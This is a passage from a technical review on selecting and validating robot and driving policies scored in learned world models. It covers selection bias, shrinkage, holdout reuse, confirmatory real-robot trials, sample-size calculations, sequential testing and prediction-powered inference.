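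Accuracy on single rollouts doesn't fully explain the results. The other simulators were 71% to 73% accurate, so the same calculation would give them nearly the same gains, but they didn't achieve them. Zheng and colleagues point out that a video can be good enough to tell success from failure and still lead to the wrong ranking of two similar plans. Training WorldLine without failed attempts barely changed the gain for π0.5 but lowered LingBot-VLA's success rate by 10.8 points.

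Like choosing among finished checkpoints, choosing among 32 plans is much weaker selection than reinforcement learning, because every plan comes from the unmodified policy.

### Driving policies

Developers of driving policies use the same idea, partly because a policy that only copies recorded human driving rarely sees what to do after drifting out of its lane. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes how comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, lets the policy drive in a simulator built from real recordings. There, the policy experiences the results of its own steering and learns to recover.

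They compare two simulators. One re-renders recorded video from the simulated car's current position, and the other is a learned world model. They argue that the world model can overcome the limits of re-rendering with more data and computing power, and they believe theirs is the first policy trained in this way in a world model to be deployed in the real world.

Because this policy learns to imitate human driving, it has less to gain from a flaw in the simulator than a policy that maximises a simulated reward. But if re-rendered images become more distorted the further the car drifts from the recorded path, the policy could still learn to steer by the distortion, which a real camera would not show. This risk is inferred from how re-rendering works, whereas researchers observed the problem with the cube-pushing arm.

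*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning inside a world model. In closed-loop simulation, it had fewer collisions, completed more scenarios and kept a longer time to collision than a strong policy without this training. The test simulator may share errors with the world model, which would favour the trained policy. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that training in learned models makes a driving policy's performance sensitive to the models' errors and bias.

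### Success against the amount of training

The theory of harder selection predicts that real success may rise and then fall as training continues. None of the four studies that trained robot policies by reinforcement learning plots success on a real robot against the amount of training. Liu and colleagues plot learning curves for their two real tasks, but they scored the policies inside the world model. They tested only the finished policies on hardware, and the second round used a different world model, so the three measurements don't show how real success changes with continued training against one model.

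Some of the studies use a hand-built simulator as a stand-in for reality. Jiang and colleagues show that success inside the world model can keep rising while success in LIBERO lags behind. The two success rates agreed better after they refitted the world model to the improved policy. Shang and colleagues found that nearly all their world models kept improving the policy to some degree as training on the bell task continued. Chen and colleagues tested HaWMPO in LIBERO at three points in training, with and without its discount.

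| Task group | Discount | 80 steps | 120 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | No | 61.6% | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| Spatial | Yes | 73.2% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| Object | No | 50.4% | 54.2% | 49.6% |
| Object | Yes | 52.8% | 52.8% | 52.2% |
| Goal | No | 60.4% | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| Goal | Yes | 60.2% | 60.6% | 61.6% |

Only the Object group without the discount clearly rises and then falls, from 54.2% to 49.6%. If each figure comes from 500 test rollouts, the number Liu and colleagues used in LIBERO, that fall would be about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be noise. The other groups were still improving or level after 200 steps, so they might have declined with more steps.

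Reproducing this table on real robots would take a long time if the drop were small. Detecting a five-point drop takes about 800 trials per checkpoint, or about 160 hours for five checkpoints. Detecting a 20-point drop would take about 50 trials per checkpoint, or ten hours for all five.

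## Selection rules that reduce the loss

Before any real trial, a developer can lower the forecast for the winner, rank candidates by something other than the raw score, and rerun them in simulation. These steps mostly take computing time. In the 50-checkpoint example, they help less than testing several candidates in real trials.

### Shrinking the scores

Shrinkage replaces each score S with a forecast closer to the average of its group:

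forecast = μ + *w*(S − μ), where *w* = *s*²/(*s*² + *d*² + *v*²).

Here μ is the group's average, and *s*, *d* and *v* are the standard deviations of the true rates, the evaluator bias and the sampling noise. In the example *w* is 0.22, so the forecast for the winner, which scored 84%, is 65%.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian form of this correction. The blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the analyst specifies how the true values probably vary and how accurate the estimates are, applies Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by their posterior means.

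If *w* is the same for every checkpoint, shrinkage doesn't change the order, so the developer deploys the same checkpoint but expects less of it. The order can change when the evaluator is less reliable for some candidates. Suppose some checkpoints move much like the recorded demonstrations, and the bias in their scores has a standard deviation of 4 points. Others move in unfamiliar ways, and the bias in their scores has a standard deviation of 12. With 100 rollouts each, *w* is 0.38 for the familiar checkpoints and 0.13 for the unfamiliar ones. A familiar checkpoint that scores 72% then has a forecast of 64.6%, higher than the 62.6% forecast for an unfamiliar one that scores 80%.

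The order can also change when candidates come from several training runs and the developer shrinks each score towards its run's average. If run A averages 70% and run B 55%, a checkpoint from A that scores 76% gets a forecast of 71%, and one from B that scores 78% gets 60%. This is right if A's policies really are better, but not if the world model overrates the way all of A's policies move, and the developer can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

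The hardest part is finding *w*, because a developer can't separate real differences from evaluator bias using the scores alone. In the example, a developer who attributes all the spread beyond sampling noise to real differences gets *w* = 0.79 and forecasts 79% for the winner, about 13.5 points too high.

Mudd (2025) proposes a shrinkage method for companies that test many product changes on their users. It adjusts each experiment separately to make the result less sensitive to wrong assumptions about the true values. The overestimates in these tests come from sampling variation, whose size a company can calculate. The bias of a world model used as an evaluator is harder to measure without real trials.

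A world model can rank policies well but predict their scores poorly, as the Veo simulator does. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on seven policies for PushT, a block-pushing task, with 300 paired trials per policy. The version with the highest correlation (0.974) had a score error of 0.036, while the other two had correlations of 0.946 and 0.928 and score errors of 0.010. Seven policies are too few to show that the first version ranks better than the others.

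### Ranking by a lower bound

Another rule ranks candidates by a cautious estimate, the score minus a multiple of the error's standard deviation. A multiple of 1.645 gives a 95% lower bound, which should exceed the true rate only 5% of the time.

Developers may account for sampling noise, which is easy to calculate, but leave out the bias. A winner that scores 84% over 100 rollouts then has a lower bound of 78%, about 13 points above the winner's expected true rate. Including the bias lowers the bound to 68%, which still exceeds the winner's true rate about 70% of the time because the 95% guarantee holds only for a checkpoint chosen in advance.

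Calculating the bound after shrinkage solves this problem. The winner's forecast is 65.3%, with a remaining standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the bound is 58%. This bound stays valid after selection if the assumed spreads are right, because applying Bayes' rule already corrects for the high score.

Ranking candidates by their lower bounds changes the order only when the candidates' uncertainties differ. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar motions, the lower bound on the raw score is 62% for the familiar checkpoint and 59% for the unfamiliar one, so this rule also prefers the familiar checkpoint. MOPO applies a similar penalty during training.

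The drawback of this caution is that it tends to favour policies close to what the data already cover. Bastani and colleagues (2025) examined the trade-off for decisions such as assigning treatments to patients. They ranked policies by expected improvement divided by its standard error. The top policy stayed close to the one that had collected the data and offered a small improvement with high statistical certainty. Policies with larger expected improvements had lower statistical certainty.

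A lower bound therefore suits a developer who must deploy a policy without testing it. A developer who can test several candidates has less reason to avoid uncertain ones, because real trials can show which are bad and which are very good.

### New seeds, new scenes and a second evaluator

How much inflation a rerun in simulation removes from the winner's score depends on what the developer changes:

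- **New random seeds** change the random draws in the video model and the policy. This removes the luck of the original rollouts.
- **New scenes** also remove the luck of the original start frames, such as ten photographs in which the cup happened to stand where this policy grasps well.
- **A second evaluator** removes errors specific to the first world model and judge.

The table shows these checks applied to the winner, whose expected true rate is 65.3%. The calculations assume that a quarter of the bias variance comes from the choice of scenes and the rest from the world model and the judge.

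| Check | Winner's expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 83.9% |
| New seeds | 78.8% |
| New seeds and scenes | 75.4% |
| New seeds, scenes and evaluator, with half of the remaining bias variance shared | 70.4% |
| New seeds, scenes and evaluator, with no shared bias | 65.3% |

The effect of new scenes has an analogue in language models. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) analyzes 75 completed training runs, with the test questions split into two halves. For each run, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, then measured its lead over the run's last checkpoint on both halves. The lead was 1.33 percentage points on the half used for selection and 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34). The researchers call the difference "same-item optimism".

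Almost all of the apparent gain therefore came from the particular questions. In a related test on 60 mathematics runs, increasing the selection set from 32 questions to just over 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's score by 0.32 points, but that checkpoint still didn't clearly beat the last one. A robot developer could make the same comparison, because a selection rule that can't beat the last checkpoint isn't worth its computing time. However, new scenes in a world model still carry that model's errors, a problem Chang and colleagues didn't face because they checked answers against known correct ones.

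A second evaluator helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. Two world models trained on the same demonstrations can share many errors, and two that started from the same pretrained video model may share its faults even if their robot data differ. Two evaluators that use the same judge share its mistakes. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) found a similar pattern in a machine-learning contest on photo ratings. Blum and Hardt repeatedly split the contest's private test data at random, and the top 50 entries tended to score too high together or too low together. The paper attributes this to related models that failed on roughly the same items.

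Agreement between evaluators can't reveal a shared bias. If the two evaluators' errors are independent, the correlation between their scores across the checkpoints equals *w*, or 0.22 in the example. A developer could then estimate *w* from the correlation, although with 50 checkpoints the standard error is about 0.14. If the evaluators share half of their bias variance, the expected correlation rises to 0.50. A developer who used that as *w* would forecast 72% for the winner instead of 65%.

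Checking only the winner corrects its forecast but doesn't change which policy is chosen. To choose a better policy, the developer has to score all the candidates again. Averaging the scores from two evaluators raises the winner's expected true rate from 65.3% to 66.8% if their errors are independent, to 66.1% if they share half of the bias variance, and to 65.6% if they share all of it. Doubling the rollouts in one evaluator also gives 65.6%.

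### What happens when a test set is reused

A developer who reads each score before deciding what to train next can overfit to a fixed set of scenes. If the developer fixes *k* candidates in advance and tests them on *n* scenes, the largest sampling error grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). Blum and Hardt show that the error can grow as √(*k*/*n*) if each candidate can depend on earlier scores. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by about 1.7 and the second by 10.

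Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this with random data in *The reusable holdout*. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It was over 63% accurate on the holdout set because each attribute matched the holdout labels slightly by chance, and combining the attributes added up these small effects.

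A developer who keeps every small change that raises the score on the same 170 start frames can accumulate gains that are due to chance in the same way. Using fresh scenes in every round would prevent this, but *Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork and colleagues) notes that the data needed then grows in proportion to the number of adaptive questions.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' alternative, Thresholdout, lets the analyst reuse one holdout set by limiting what each answer reveals. Applied to robot scenes, with one set open to the developer and another locked, it would work as follows:

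1. Compute the policy's average success on the open scenes and on the locked scenes.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, report the average on the open scenes.
3. Otherwise, report the average on the locked scenes with random noise added.

If a policy scored 74% on the open scenes and 73% on the locked ones, the reported score would usually be 74%, so the developer would learn almost nothing about the locked scenes. If it scored 62% on the locked scenes, the reported score would be about 62%.

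The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the locked set, as long as the number of policies that fail the check grows no faster than the square of that size. The guarantee assumes that the scenes are drawn independently from the conditions of interest, that each result lies between 0 and 1, and that the developer has no other access to the locked scenes.

Current robot test sets are too small to support a narrow threshold. With 170 scenes in each set and success rates near 50%, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5.4 points, so it would often cross a 4-point threshold by chance. Reducing that error to 1 point takes 5,000 scenes in each set.

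A simpler method is to report only whether a policy passed. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) explains why short answers help. Ten pass/fail answers can lead a developer with a fixed procedure to at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 final policies. For any one of them, the chance that its average on 3,000 independent scenes is off by more than 5 points is at most 2e^(−15), or about 0.00006%. Multiplying by 1,024 shows that the chance of such an error for the final policy is at most about 0.06%, however the developer used the answers. With 170 scenes, the same calculation gives no useful limit.

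### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best, so small lucky improvements give the next attempt no feedback to build on. With *k* submissions and *n* test examples, its error grows at most as (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which increases far more slowly with *k* than √(*k*/*n*) does.

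A second version of the Ladder sets the margin from the data. It compares a new submission with the best one so far, item by item, and requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference. Suppose the best policy so far succeeds in 70% of 1,000 locked scenes, and a new policy's outcome differs in 20% of them. The standard error is 1.4 points, so the Ladder would report a new score of 72% but not one of 71%. This version is a rule of thumb and lacks the formal guarantee.

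The guarantee for the fixed margin also assumes independently drawn test items. It covers only the best score so far, so the Ladder doesn't estimate how good a rejected policy is. The guarantee weakens if one developer uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem would arise if several teams shared results while each used its own Ladder on the same scenes.

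Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from the photo-rating contest with the Ladder and got almost the same rankings as the original leaderboard, so the Ladder did little harm there. The replay doesn't show a benefit, because the contest had little overfitting to begin with. In a simulated attack, however, random submissions combined by majority vote quickly inflated the ordinary leaderboard's score but barely affected the Ladder's.

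Both methods protect only against overfitting to particular scenes. A world model's systematic errors affect open and locked scenes alike, so Thresholdout can confirm a score that is too high.

### The gain from a shortlist

Testing several high-scoring policies in real trials reduces the loss from both bias and noise. The table gives the expected gain over the average checkpoint in the 50-checkpoint example if the developer tests some candidates and keeps the best of them, assuming the trials identify it without error.

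| Candidates tested | Gain if chosen by score | Gain if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 points | 0 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

Deploying the checkpoint the evaluator scores highest gains about 5 of the 11 available points, and testing its top five and deploying the best gains about 9. The top-scoring checkpoint gains slightly less than the best of five random checkpoints. Choosing the five with the evaluator instead of at random adds 3.4 points, more than any of the simulated rechecks adds.

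Tests of RACE, the method that ranks checkpoints from demonstrations without a world model, provide direct evidence for using shortlists. In simulated tests with 12 checkpoints per run, Kim and colleagues found that RACE ranked the best checkpoint first in 44% of runs and among the top five in 95%. Random choice would give 8% and 42%. The benefit depends on the score used for ranking. When the reference data came from a policy's own successful attempts, RACE's top five included the best checkpoint in 90% of runs, compared with only 15% for the top five by validation loss.

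Neighbouring checkpoints tend to be similar, so testing five of them adds little information. A developer can instead shortlist checkpoints from different runs or stages of training.

A shortlist can also fail if many candidates exploit the same evaluator error. In the earlier example where 2% of policies trigger a flaw and score slightly above the good ones, the top five would all be flawed 0.3% of the time with 50 candidates and 37% of the time with 200. With 200 candidates, filling two of the five places at random lowers the chance of having no good policy on the shortlist to about 20%. In the 50-checkpoint example, where there is no such flaw, doing this lowers expected success by about half a point.

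## Confirmatory real trials for shortlisted policies

A confirmatory trial is a real trial that the developer runs after selection, on fresh conditions, under a plan fixed in advance. It removes evaluator bias because the policy's performance is measured directly, without a learned model. The remaining errors come from running few trials, from how people set up and score them, and from choosing among shortlisted policies by their real results.

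### Criteria and conditions

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend writing detailed success criteria before trials begin. Three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate over the table, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two called it a failure and one a success. A criterion that mentioned the cup's final position would have resolved the disagreement. They suggest that the person who designed the behaviour should write the criteria and someone else should apply them, because a second reader notices ambiguities.

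The plan should also state the distribution of test conditions, and the developer should draw each trial's scene from it at random. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* for a task in which a robot arm puts a carrot on a plate. The carrot started in one of three places with equal probability. In 80% of trials the scene held no other objects, and in 20% it held two, drawn from a list that included an apple, a sponge and a spoon. Random draws stop the developer from favouring easy scenes, and readers can see from the stated distribution which conditions the result covers.

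Repeating a few scenes many times is a weak substitute for testing more scenes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies 25 times each, five times from each of five starting conditions. The first policy succeeded in 72% of runs and the second in 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the conditions, so the whole difference came from the other two, where the first succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the second in 5 of 10.

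Suppose a policy succeeds 70% of the time overall, and its success rate varies between starting conditions with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Fifty trials on 50 different conditions give a standard error of 6.5 points. Ten trials on each of five conditions, also 50 in total, give a standard error of 18 points.

### Running the policies side by side

The Toyota Research Institute used a careful version of this protocol to study large behavior models, which are robot policies pretrained on demonstrations of many tasks. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, report 1,800 real trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. They grouped the trials into bundles, each containing one trial of every policy from the same starting condition:

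1. Put the policies in random order, without telling the evaluator which is which.
2. Arrange the objects to match a picture of the starting scene, laid over the live camera image.
3. Run the first policy and answer a list of yes/no questions about what it did.
4. Restore the scene and run the next policy, until every policy has had a turn.
5. Move on to the next starting condition.

Blinding evaluators to which policy is running keeps them from giving a favoured policy an easier scene or a generous score. Randomizing the order of trials spreads changes in lighting and other conditions across all the policies.

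Each bundle should include the incumbent, which is the policy the developer would otherwise keep, such as the version already in use or the last checkpoint of the run. The incumbent's old success rate is a poor substitute for new trials. After Kress-Gazit and colleagues' laboratory was reorganised, they reran one of their shirt-folding policies from four of the same starting conditions. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the reorganisation and succeeded in none of eight afterwards. If its true success rate had not changed, a split that extreme would occur about 0.2% of the time. A new policy tested only after the reorganisation could have looked far worse than the old policy's record even if it was the better policy.

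The yes/no questions tell a developer much more about why a policy fails than its success rate alone. In a pancake task, one of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' policies succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs (17%). It flipped the pancake in all 23 but nearly always failed when picking it up.

Trial scores also need checking. Barreiros and colleagues had a separate group review about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts. The reviewers disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases and with 6.3% of the answers to the detailed questions. Errors at these rates matter little when two policies differ by 20 points, but more when they differ by three.

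### How many trials

Sixteen successes in 20 trials is a success rate of 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With 40 successes in 50 trials, the interval narrows to 66% to 90%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) reports that most studies use few trials, such as 20 to 40.

Comparing two policies takes more trials, because both results are noisy. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of trials per policy is roughly

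n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. The hours in the table assume 25 trials an hour, the rate reported for OpenVLA.

| True success rates | Trials per policy | Hours for both policies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 3 |
| 60% and 80% | 79 | 6 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 23 |
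| 75% and 80% | 1,090 | 87 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. The earlier figure of 800 trials for a five-point gap near 50% comes from setting the gap equal to two standard errors, which gives only about an even chance of detecting it. An 80% chance requires about 1,570 trials.

With 50 trials per policy and success rates near 50%, a test can reliably detect a gap of about 27 points. Barreiros and colleagues made their tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50% so that differences between policies would show. Even so, only two of five long, complex tasks showed a clearly higher success rate for their pretrained and fine-tuned policies than for policies trained from scratch, though the advantage was clear when they pooled the tasks. They warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because their samples are too small.

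Testing both policies from the same starting conditions can reduce the number of trials needed. If scenes that are hard for one policy tend to be hard for the other, their outcomes are correlated, and some of the random variation cancels when they are compared. With a correlation of 0.5, distinguishing a 70% success rate from an 80% one takes about 150 trials per policy instead of 290, provided the analysis pairs results from the same starting conditions. Simulated rollouts can also reduce the number of real trials, by 20% to 25% in Badithela and colleagues' experiments.

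### The winner's curse in real trials

Choosing the best policy from real trials of a shortlist is another round of selection. Suppose five policies all have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 50 trials. The standard error of each measured rate is 5.7 points, and the highest of the five measured rates will be about 86.5% on average. A developer who reports that rate overstates the policy's true success rate by about 6.5 points, even though every trial took place on a real robot.

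The 50-checkpoint example gives almost the same answer when the true rates differ. The evaluator's top five checkpoints have an average true rate of 64%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The table shows the results when the developer tests all five and keeps the one with the most successes.

| Trials per policy | Winner's measured rate | Winner's true rate | Overstatement in points | Hours |
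|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.5% | 66.0% | 11.5 | 4 |
| 50 | 73.5% | 66.9% | 6.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 71.7% | 67.6% | 4.1 | 20 |
| 200 | 70.6% | 68.2% | 2.4 | 40 |

If the trials identified the best of the five policies without error, the chosen policy would have a true rate of 69.2%, so even 20 trials per policy capture a useful part of the gain. The reported rate is overstated and needs more correction than the choice of policy. The evaluator's errors don't add to this overstatement, because they are unrelated to chance in the real trials.

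### Correcting the winner's rate

The simplest correction is to run fresh trials of the winning policy on new conditions and report only those results. Real trials have no evaluator bias, so this removes the whole overstatement, which a rerun in the world model would not do. In the example, 100 fresh trials take four hours and give an estimate centred on the true rate of about 67%, with a 95% interval of about 9 points either way.

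The protection disappears if the developer keeps testing until a policy passes. Suppose the pass mark is 14 successes in 20 fresh trials and five candidates each have a true success rate of 60%. Each has a 25% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 76%. The plan therefore has to specify how many candidates the developer may test and what happens after a failure.

A correction for multiple comparisons keeps the original trials and makes the conclusions more cautious. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For five policies, it replaces each 95% interval with a 99% interval, which is about 31% wider. All five intervals then contain their true rates at least 95% of the time. The winner's interval is valid, but it is still centred on the inflated rate.

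The number of pairwise comparisons grows faster than the number of policies. Five candidates and an incumbent make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, uncorrected tests of every pair at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive roughly a third of the time. Barreiros and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction to every pair of policies within a task. They don't correct across tasks because that would make each test too strict, so a figure covering many tasks can still show differences that aren't real.

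The correction also raises the number of trials. Distinguishing a 70% success rate from 80% takes about 530 trials per policy when the test covers all 15 pairs, and about 430 when it covers only the five comparisons with the incumbent. Choosing a winner with 50 trials per policy, then running 290 fresh trials each of the winner and the incumbent, takes 880 trials, compared with 2,580 for the five corrected comparisons. This smaller plan is more likely to choose a policy that isn't quite the best of the five.

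The third option is to adjust the estimate for the fact that the policy won. The economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed methods for this in *Inference on Winners* (2024). Let *x* be the winner's measured rate, L the runner-up's and σ the standard error. Because the winner had to beat L, its measured rate comes from a normal distribution with everything below L cut off. The corrected estimate is the value *m* for which

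[1 − Φ((*x* − *m*)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((L − *m*)/σ)] = 1/2,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the true rate were *m*, half of all winning results would be higher than *x* and half lower.

The correction is larger when the runner-up's result is closer to the winner's. Suppose the winner succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, or 76%, with a standard error of 6 points. If the runner-up succeeded in 33, the corrected estimate is still nearly 76%. If the runner-up succeeded in 37, the estimate drops to about 65%, and a 95% interval calculated the same way runs from about 9% to 86%. Andrews and colleagues also offer hybrid methods that avoid such wide intervals.

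A robot developer can usually get a better answer by running a few hours of fresh trials. The conditional method is more useful when nobody can run the policy again, for example because the robot has changed or the results come from a published study.

Even with these corrections, a small improvement is hard to prove. If the incumbent succeeds 60% of the time and the winner 66.9%, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 760 trials per policy, or 61 hours for both. With 290 trials each, the probability is about 41%. The developer may still sensibly deploy the winner, since the evidence favours it, but can't claim to have shown that it is better.

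### Stopping early

A fixed number of trials is wasteful when one policy is obviously better. However, checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the difference is significant makes false positives more likely. If two policies are equally good, applying an ordinary 5% test after every 10 trials, up to 50, will wrongly show a difference about 14% of the time. Adding trials after an inconclusive test also makes false positives more likely.

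Snyder and colleagues' method, STEP, lets developers check the results after every trial. The developer first sets a maximum number of trials per policy and an acceptable chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better. STEP spreads that chance evenly over the trials. With a maximum of 50 trials and a 5% limit, each trial adds 0.1 percentage points to the allowed chance, so the chance of such an error within the first 20 trials is at most 2%.

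Before testing starts, a program goes through the trial numbers in order and lists, for each one, the pairs of success counts at which the test can stop. These pairs would be so rare if the policies were equally good that stopping there keeps the false-positive rate within the limit. The developer then runs one trial of each policy at a time and stops if the two success counts are on the list for that trial number. The limit holds whatever the true success rates are. If the developer reaches the maximum number of trials without stopping, the comparison remains undecided.

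Snyder and colleagues tested this on two checkpoints from one training run of a towel-folding policy, saved after 10,000 and 80,000 training steps. Over 50 trials each, the checkpoints succeeded 56% and 92% of the time. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials per policy with a maximum of 50, and after 23 with a maximum of 500, so raising the maximum tenfold added only four trials per policy. The later checkpoint's action error on held-out data was only 16% lower, although its failure rate fell from 44% to 8%.

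Sequential testing gave no such savings when the policies' success rates were closer. On the carrot task, OpenVLA succeeded in 76 of 100 trials and Octo, another general-purpose policy, in 68. Neither STEP nor the other sequential tests reached a decision, but this doesn't show that the two policies are equally good. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming a gap of this size would take about 500 trials per policy, close to the 490 given by the fixed-sample formula.

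STEP requires a maximum number of trials to be set in advance, and it handles only success or failure, so graded scores require a different test. Another family of sequential tests sets no limit on the number of trials, but in Snyder and colleagues' simulations these tests were less likely than STEP to detect small differences between policies within 500 trials.

Early stopping also exaggerates the measured gap between policies on average, because a test tends to stop just after the new policy has had a lucky run. A developer who needs to know the success rate as well as which policy is better should run a fixed number of further trials and report the rate from those.

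Snyder and colleagues cite Goodhart's law to warn that if statistical significance becomes the target, researchers may adopt practices that produce it without producing better policies. If a team runs eight comparisons between equally good policies and publishes only the significant results, it has about a one-in-three chance of finding something to publish, even if every test is valid.

### Comparisons across many sites

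A single laboratory has a limited range of tables, cameras and lighting conditions. RoboArena, whose leaderboard Jeon and colleagues used to check RoboWorld, spreads testing over a network of evaluators with the same type of robot. Each evaluator runs two policies on the same task and compares them, and RoboArena combines the comparisons into a ranking.

*RoboArena* (2025) describes a test of this design on seven openly available policies. To get a reference ranking, evaluators followed each two-policy comparison by scoring the other five policies on the same task, so every policy attempted every task. The study also compared RoboArena with a conventional evaluation that used 17 standardised tasks and 44 episodes per policy in a narrower set of environments. With 44 episodes, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, which does not include any error from the 17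 tasks being unrepresentative of other kitchens and offices.

Two-policy comparisons can rank policies that were never compared directly. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for this, each policy has a strength θ, and policy *i* beats policy *j* with probability 1/(1 + e^(θ*ⱼ* − θ*ᵢ*)). If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the strengths of A and B differ by 1, as do those of B and C, and the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time. The model assumes that a single number describes each policy. Its ranking would be misleading if A were good at grasping, C were good at following instructions, and the sites tested these skills in different proportions.

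A distributed ranking is good evidence about which general-purpose policy to start from. It is less useful for choosing among five checkpoints of one policy for a particular factory, because the developer cares about one distribution of conditions and the differences between checkpoints are small.

### Rare failures and changed conditions

If a policy completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a policy that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing so. The bound is about 6% after 50 trials without a failure and 0.1% after about 3,000, which would take 120 hours at 25 trials an hour.

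A policy that drops a glass once in 1,000 attempts has about a 74% chance of dropping none in 300 trials. A low average failure rate may also hide a situation in which the policy nearly always fails, such as a transparent lid under strong sunlight. If the sampled conditions never include that situation, more trials won't reveal the failure. Developers can test suspected dangers separately, but results from deliberately difficult scenes don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

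The result also applies only to the conditions in the plan. The final of the REAL-I challenge repeated the three tasks from the previous real-robot stage at a new location, with different lighting, table layout and object positions. The earlier ranking was a poor guide to the final one. Among the six teams in Wang and colleagues' results table, Youth2Real fell from the third-highest score to the lowest, and Deeptouch.ai rose from the lowest to the third-highest. The location doesn't explain all of the change, because teams could use new training data between the stages.

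Changed conditions can also alter the gap between two policies. In simulation, Barreiros and colleagues found that their fine-tuned policies clearly outperformed policies trained from scratch on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when they changed features such as lighting, textures and camera positions. If the robot will work at several sites, the plan should therefore include trials at each site, with results reported separately.

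Finally, the trial results apply only to the checkpoint tested. Barreiros and colleagues note that their intervals leave out the randomness of training, so a second run with the same data and settings could produce a better or worse policy. A retrained policy therefore needs new confirmatory trials, even if the hyperparameters are unchanged.

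## Combining simulated rollouts with a few real trials

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a few unbiased real trials with many biased simulated rollouts. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for studies with a few careful measurements and many machine-learning predictions, such as galaxy surveys in which people label some images and a vision model labels the rest.

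For a robot, the careful measurements are real trials and the predictions are simulated rollouts. The method also needs paired trials, in which the same policy attempts the same scene on the robot and in the evaluator.

### The corrected estimate

The developer draws *n* + *N* scenes at random from the real conditions of interest. In *n* of them, also chosen at random, the policy runs both on the robot and in the evaluator. In the other *N* it runs only in the evaluator. Let Y be the real outcome in a scene (1 for success, 0 for failure) and F the simulated outcome. The estimate of the true success rate is

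estimate = average of F over the *N* extra scenes + average of (Y − F) over the *n* paired scenes.

The second term is the rectifier, the success rate in real trials minus the success rate in the matching rollouts. If a policy succeeds in 65 of 100 real trials, 75 of the 100 matching rollouts, and 76% of 10,000 extra rollouts, the rectifier is −10 points and the estimate is 66%.

This estimate is unbiased no matter how wrong the evaluator is. If the evaluator's long-run success rate for the policy is *q* and the true rate is *p*, the first term averages *q* and the rectifier averages *p* − *q*, so the sum averages *p*. If the evaluator labeled every rollout a success, the estimate would equal the real success rate in the paired trials, so the simulated rollouts would neither help nor hurt.

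Rearranging the terms makes it clearer what the simulated rollouts contribute:

estimate = real success rate + (simulated rate on extra scenes − simulated rate on paired scenes).

If the evaluator overrates the policy, it inflates both simulated rates, so the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference shows whether the paired scenes happened to be easier or harder than usual. In the example they were one point harder, so the estimate rises from 65% to 66%.

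The proof assumes that the paired and extra scenes come from the same distribution and that the policy and evaluator stay fixed. The variance formulas below also assume independent trials. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that robot trials can be correlated because they share a setup or an operator.

### When the correction saves real trials

With real trials alone, the variance of the estimate is Var(Y)/*n*. With PPI it is

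Var(F)/*N* + Var(Y − F)/*n*.

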